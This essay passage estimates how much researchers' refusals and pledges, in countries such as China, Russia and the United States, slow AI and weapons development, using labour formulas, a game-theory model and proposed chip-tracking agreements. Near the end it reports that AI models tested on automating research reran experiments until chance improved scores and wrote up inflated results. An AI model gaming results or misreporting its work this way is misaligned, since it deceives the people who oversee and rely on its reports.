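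Russia's treason cases against hypersonics researchers are harsher than anything reported about AI researchers in China. Between June 2022 and April 2023, the security service arrested Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev, who worked at a Novosibirsk institute that studies flight at several times the speed of sound. In 2024, after closed trials, courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in prison and Shiplyuk, the institute's former director, to 15. Reuters reported that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of giving secrets to China at a 2017 conference, and that he insisted the information was freely available online.

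None of the three had refused to work for the state. In an open letter in May 2023, their colleagues protested that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks for secrets. The colleagues said they no longer understood how to do their own jobs. If ordinary, approved conference talks can lead to 14 years in prison, a Russian weapons scientist has good reason to avoid foreigners, including any who might invite him to sign a pledge. The arrests may also have hurt the weapons programme, since the colleagues warned that young researchers were leaving the field.

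### Leaving instead of refusing

Moving abroad is the obvious alternative for a researcher who can't safely object at home, but it is a poor substitute for a pledge. She leaves quietly, often without giving a reason, so her colleagues learn nothing from her departure and her employer can advertise the job the next day. She may also end up using her skills at an American company with a Pentagon contract.

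China's travel approvals reportedly apply to people whose work the authorities already consider important, so they may encourage ambitious students to leave before they attract that attention. Bloomberg's September report also describes this choice. Some of these students would never have done military work, but others might have become the senior researchers who would be hardest to replace if they refused it.

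American policy has also made it harder for researchers to leave China. The United States investigated many scientists of Chinese origin under the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that began in Donald Trump's first term, and visa restrictions still keep some out. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that he now finds it very hard to get any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

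## How much a refusal in one country slows development worldwide

When a researcher moves from Hangzhou to a laboratory in California, AI development as a whole loses very little, because she is still doing the work. It also loses little if she refuses a project and somebody else does her share, wherever that person lives. An estimate of the worldwide effect therefore needs three numbers for each country:

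lost share of the world's research labour = the sum, over all countries, of (share of the world's able researchers) × (share of them who refuse) × (share of their work that nobody replaces)

### A worked example

In the 2019 survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. Suppose the same share refuses in a country with half the world's able researchers, and employers replace 80% of the lost work, which is a guess. The country then loses 0.31 × 0.2 = 6.2% of its research labour, and the world loses half of that, 3.1%.

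Estimating the delay caused by lost labour requires another assumption, about how the speed of research depends on the number of researchers. Doubling the number rarely doubles the speed, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computer chips. A simple assumption is that speed rises with the square root of labour, so that four times as many researchers work twice as fast. Research in the country then runs at √0.938, or about 97%, of its old speed, and a two-year project there finishes 24 days late. If nobody replaces the refusers, the speed falls to √0.69, or 83%, and the project finishes about five months late.

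The square root may overstate how much refusals slow development. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a guess that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast. The post disputes an estimate by Anthropic, which implies that they would have to work roughly 40 times as fast. Progress would then scale with researchers' speed to the power of 0.43 on the post's guess and 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate, compared with 0.5 for the square root. Both estimates are about speeding researchers up, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when researchers leave.

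| How progress depends on labour | Delay if 80% is replaced | Delay if nothing is replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In direct proportion | 1.6 months | 10.8 months |
| Square root | 0.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Power of 0.43 | 0.7 months | 4.2 months |
| Power of 0.19 | 0.3 months | 1.7 months |

In every row, replacing 80% of the work removes about five-sixths of the delay. Organisers who want to slow a project should probably worry more about who will take the vacant jobs than about collecting more signatures.

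### Where the researchers work and trained

No country has half of the leading researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) traced more than 10,000 authors of papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and compared them with those from 2022.

| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of authors working there, 2022 | 27% | 46% |
| Share of authors working there, 2025 | 41% | 34% |
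| Share of authors with a first degree from there, 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| Share of those graduates who work there, 2025 | 69% | 89% |

An American pledge with the same refusal and replacement rates as before would have removed 2.9% of the world's labour in 2022 and 2.1% in 2025. The Economist, which used a smaller sample from the same conference, found that 37% of authors were in China and 32% in the United States. It calculated that China could have twice as many authors as the United States by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continued.

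The worldwide effect depends heavily on the countries where refusal is difficult. Suppose 31% of researchers refuse in every country except China, and employers replace 80% of their work, while in China 5% refuse and employers replace 95%. The United States then contributes 2.1 percentage points to the worldwide loss, and the other countries outside China contribute 1.6. China contributes only 0.1, although it has more of these researchers than any other country.

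Conference authors are an imperfect measure of who can do a given piece of work. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. American companies still tend to release the most advanced models first, so America's share of the people who can build such models is probably well above 34%. A broader count is better for work that any competent group can do. The data firm Digital Science, cited by The Economist, counts more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. Nearly half of the Chinese researchers are students, so Chinese employers will soon have many more people to choose from when someone refuses.

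### Key people, careless replacements and work abroad

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so it underestimates the effect of a refusal by the few who can do a key step. Suppose a two-year project includes a step that takes ten specialists six months, and nobody can start the next step until they finish. If five of them refuse and nobody replaces them, the step takes 8.5 months by the square-root rule, and the whole project slips by 2.5 months, three times the delay in the main example. If all ten refuse, the project stops until someone else has learned how to do the step. This is why Alex Turner concentrated on one senior colleague at Google instead of hundreds of junior ones.

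Refusers may also be concentrated where they make no difference, because people with strong objections tend to avoid the laboratories that do the work they object to. A 31% refusal rate among conference authors might therefore correspond to a rate of 5% among the people a project needs.

A different problem arises if the replacements are less careful. In an invented example, a powerful AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the most cautious members of the team refuse to build it. Their successors do the same amount of work but check less of it, which raises the chance to 12%. The refusal also delays the system by 24 days, giving everyone more time to prepare. The trade is worthwhile only if those 24 days lower the risk by more than 2 percentage points, which seems far too optimistic when the whole risk is 10%. The refusal might add less risk than this, since managers might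 have ignored the cautious people anyway. The argument also carries less weight for weapons, because someone who objects to a weapon has little reason to want it built carefully.

Work can also move abroad. If employers at home replace only 20% of the refusers' work and foreign laboratories pick up another 60%, the country in the main example loses 24.8% of its labour, four times as much as before, while the world still loses 3.1%. The country's laboratories would shrink without any additional slowdown worldwide, which would make its government less tolerant of the next pledge.

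Researchers relocate fairly slowly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions and 10 at Chinese ones. China has introduced a visa for scientists and lucrative grants but still struggles to attract foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). However, a project can continue abroad without its staff if a foreign laboratory was already working on something similar.

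When countries race separately, adding up the world's labour can also mislead, because the date the first one finishes may matter most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute MIRI, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. On that estimate, even if every American researcher refused and nobody replaced them, the first advanced system would arrive only about six months late. A refusal in China wouldn't delay the first system while American companies were ahead. The six months could be an underestimate, since Chinese companies learn from American ones and might slow down without them.

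### When an AI system does the refuser's work

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI research a model now does. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The company reported in an October securities filing that the share had passed 90% in September.

In September, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that the model does most of the task under human supervision. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports a share of about 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. None of the work ran without people. The estimate calls for some caution because Anthropic had Claude itself rate the tasks, some 15,000 from the company's internal records.

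How much an AI model weakens the effect of a refusal depends on whether it helps researchers or replaces them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude let them produce about four times as much. If 31% of such a team refuse, the company still loses 31% of its output, because the refusers would have been four times as productive too. A model that only helps researchers therefore doesn't reduce the share of output lost when some of them refuse.

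A refusal slows development less when an AI model does some of the work alone, because the refusers can withhold only the human part. If the model did 26% of the work by itself, a refusal that withheld 31% of the human work, with no replacements, would remove 23% of the total. The two-year project would then slip by 3.3 months instead of 4.9. If the model did 90%, the project would slip by 12 days. Even the 26% calculation overstates the model's independence, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

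There is good evidence that models can take over well-specified research. Anthropic regularly asks them to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude was making it about 52 times as fast. In another experiment, agents built on Claude worked on an open AI safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

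The best evidence on the other side is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. It describes a test in which two leading models had to invent a way of improving an AI system after its main training. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method from human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

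Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. A company that replaced a refuser with one of these models would need someone to check the model's work closely, so the problem of careless replacements also applies to machines. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still fell short of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which agents did all the engineering but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected the results.

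Researchers who come up with the ideas are still hard to replace, but this may not last. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and they tested only one method.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how quickly AI is taking over AI research. The evaluator METR examined Anthropic's research from inside, but reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer on the subject, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. If they are right, pledge signers may not know whether a machine has already taken over their work.

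### The conditional pledge as a game

Because a refusal in one country achieves so little, researchers might promise to refuse only if enough others do. Suppose a group in country A and a group in country B both fear the system they are building. Each group most wants both to stop, but would rather keep working than stop alone. If only one stops, the other side gets the system and the refusers have given up their careers for nothing. The numbers below are invented scores for how much each group likes an outcome, with A's score first.

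| | B's researchers refuse | B's researchers work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's researchers refuse | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A's researchers work | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, like the one the biologists faced at Asilomar. Whether both groups are refusing or both are working, neither gains by switching alone. If A's researchers think B's will really refuse with probability q, refusing is worth 4q to them and working is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so refusing is better only when q is above two-thirds.

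A conditional pledge removes the fear of stopping alone only if someone can verify that the others have stopped. A researcher in Hangzhou who quietly avoids a project can't safely announce it, so her refusal can't trigger anyone else's pledge. Her government could also let hundreds of academics sign while a secret laboratory continued the work. Researchers in China have similar difficulty verifying what Americans do. They can read about resignations from Google, but they can't see who took over the work or what a classified contract covers.

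Suppose A's researchers put q at 60%. Refusing is then worth 2.4 and working 2.6, so they keep working, even though both groups would prefer that both stop. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching B's researchers cheating, early enough for A's to return to work and score 2 instead of 0, the value of refusing rises to 2.8 and A's researchers stop. In this example, any chance of detection above 25% is enough to make refusing the better choice.

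None of this helps if one side would rather work alone than see both sides stop, as governments that want autonomous weapons often would.

### What inspectors could check

It is easier to check who holds chips than whether researchers are keeping a conscience pledge. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to track them. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would need physical access at first because methods for checking chips remotely are still immature.

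Researchers could promise to stop when inspectors confirm that no laboratory in China or the United States is training above an agreed size. Unlike a pledge that takes effect when a certain number of Chinese or American colleagues sign, this wouldn't require anyone in Hangzhou to reveal her opinions. But both governments would have to admit inspectors, so the researchers would be waiting for much of the cooperation that their pledge was supposed to replace.

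Counting chips also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring the run. They therefore also want to restrict some research, and suggest checking compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But interviews are of little use if researchers fear their government and can't leave the country.

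Researchers' most useful refusal would be declining to look for better methods, because that helps keep limits on chips effective, but it is also the hardest to verify. Chip limits would do even less to slow autonomous weapons, because software for a small drone doesn't need a huge training run.

### Refusal as information for voters and legislators

Defenders of pledges can reply that delay is the wrong measure of a refusal. Even if an employer can replace a researcher who resigns publicly, she has still told voters that someone with inside knowledge considers the work dangerous or wrong, and given legislators a reason to act.

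The main example gives a rough estimate of when this effect would outweigh the lost labour. Suppose the refusals make the country more likely to pass a law that delays the project by a year. The lost labour caused a delay of 0.78 months, so the political effect is larger if the refusals raise the chance of such a law by more than 0.78 ÷ 12, or 6.5 percentage points. An increase that large would be hard to achieve with one resignation, but it may be fairly easy if a third of a country's researchers refuse.

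Resigning makes a researcher's warning more credible, but she also stops learning what the company is doing, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from describing what she already knows. A colleague who stays and reports a specific danger could sometimes do more to bring about a law.

A law in one country has the same weakness as a refusal there, because work can continue abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American law that stopped development for a year would delay the first advanced system by only about six months. But the law would bind the people who would otherwise replace those who refuse, and it would give the government something to offer in negotiations with other countries.
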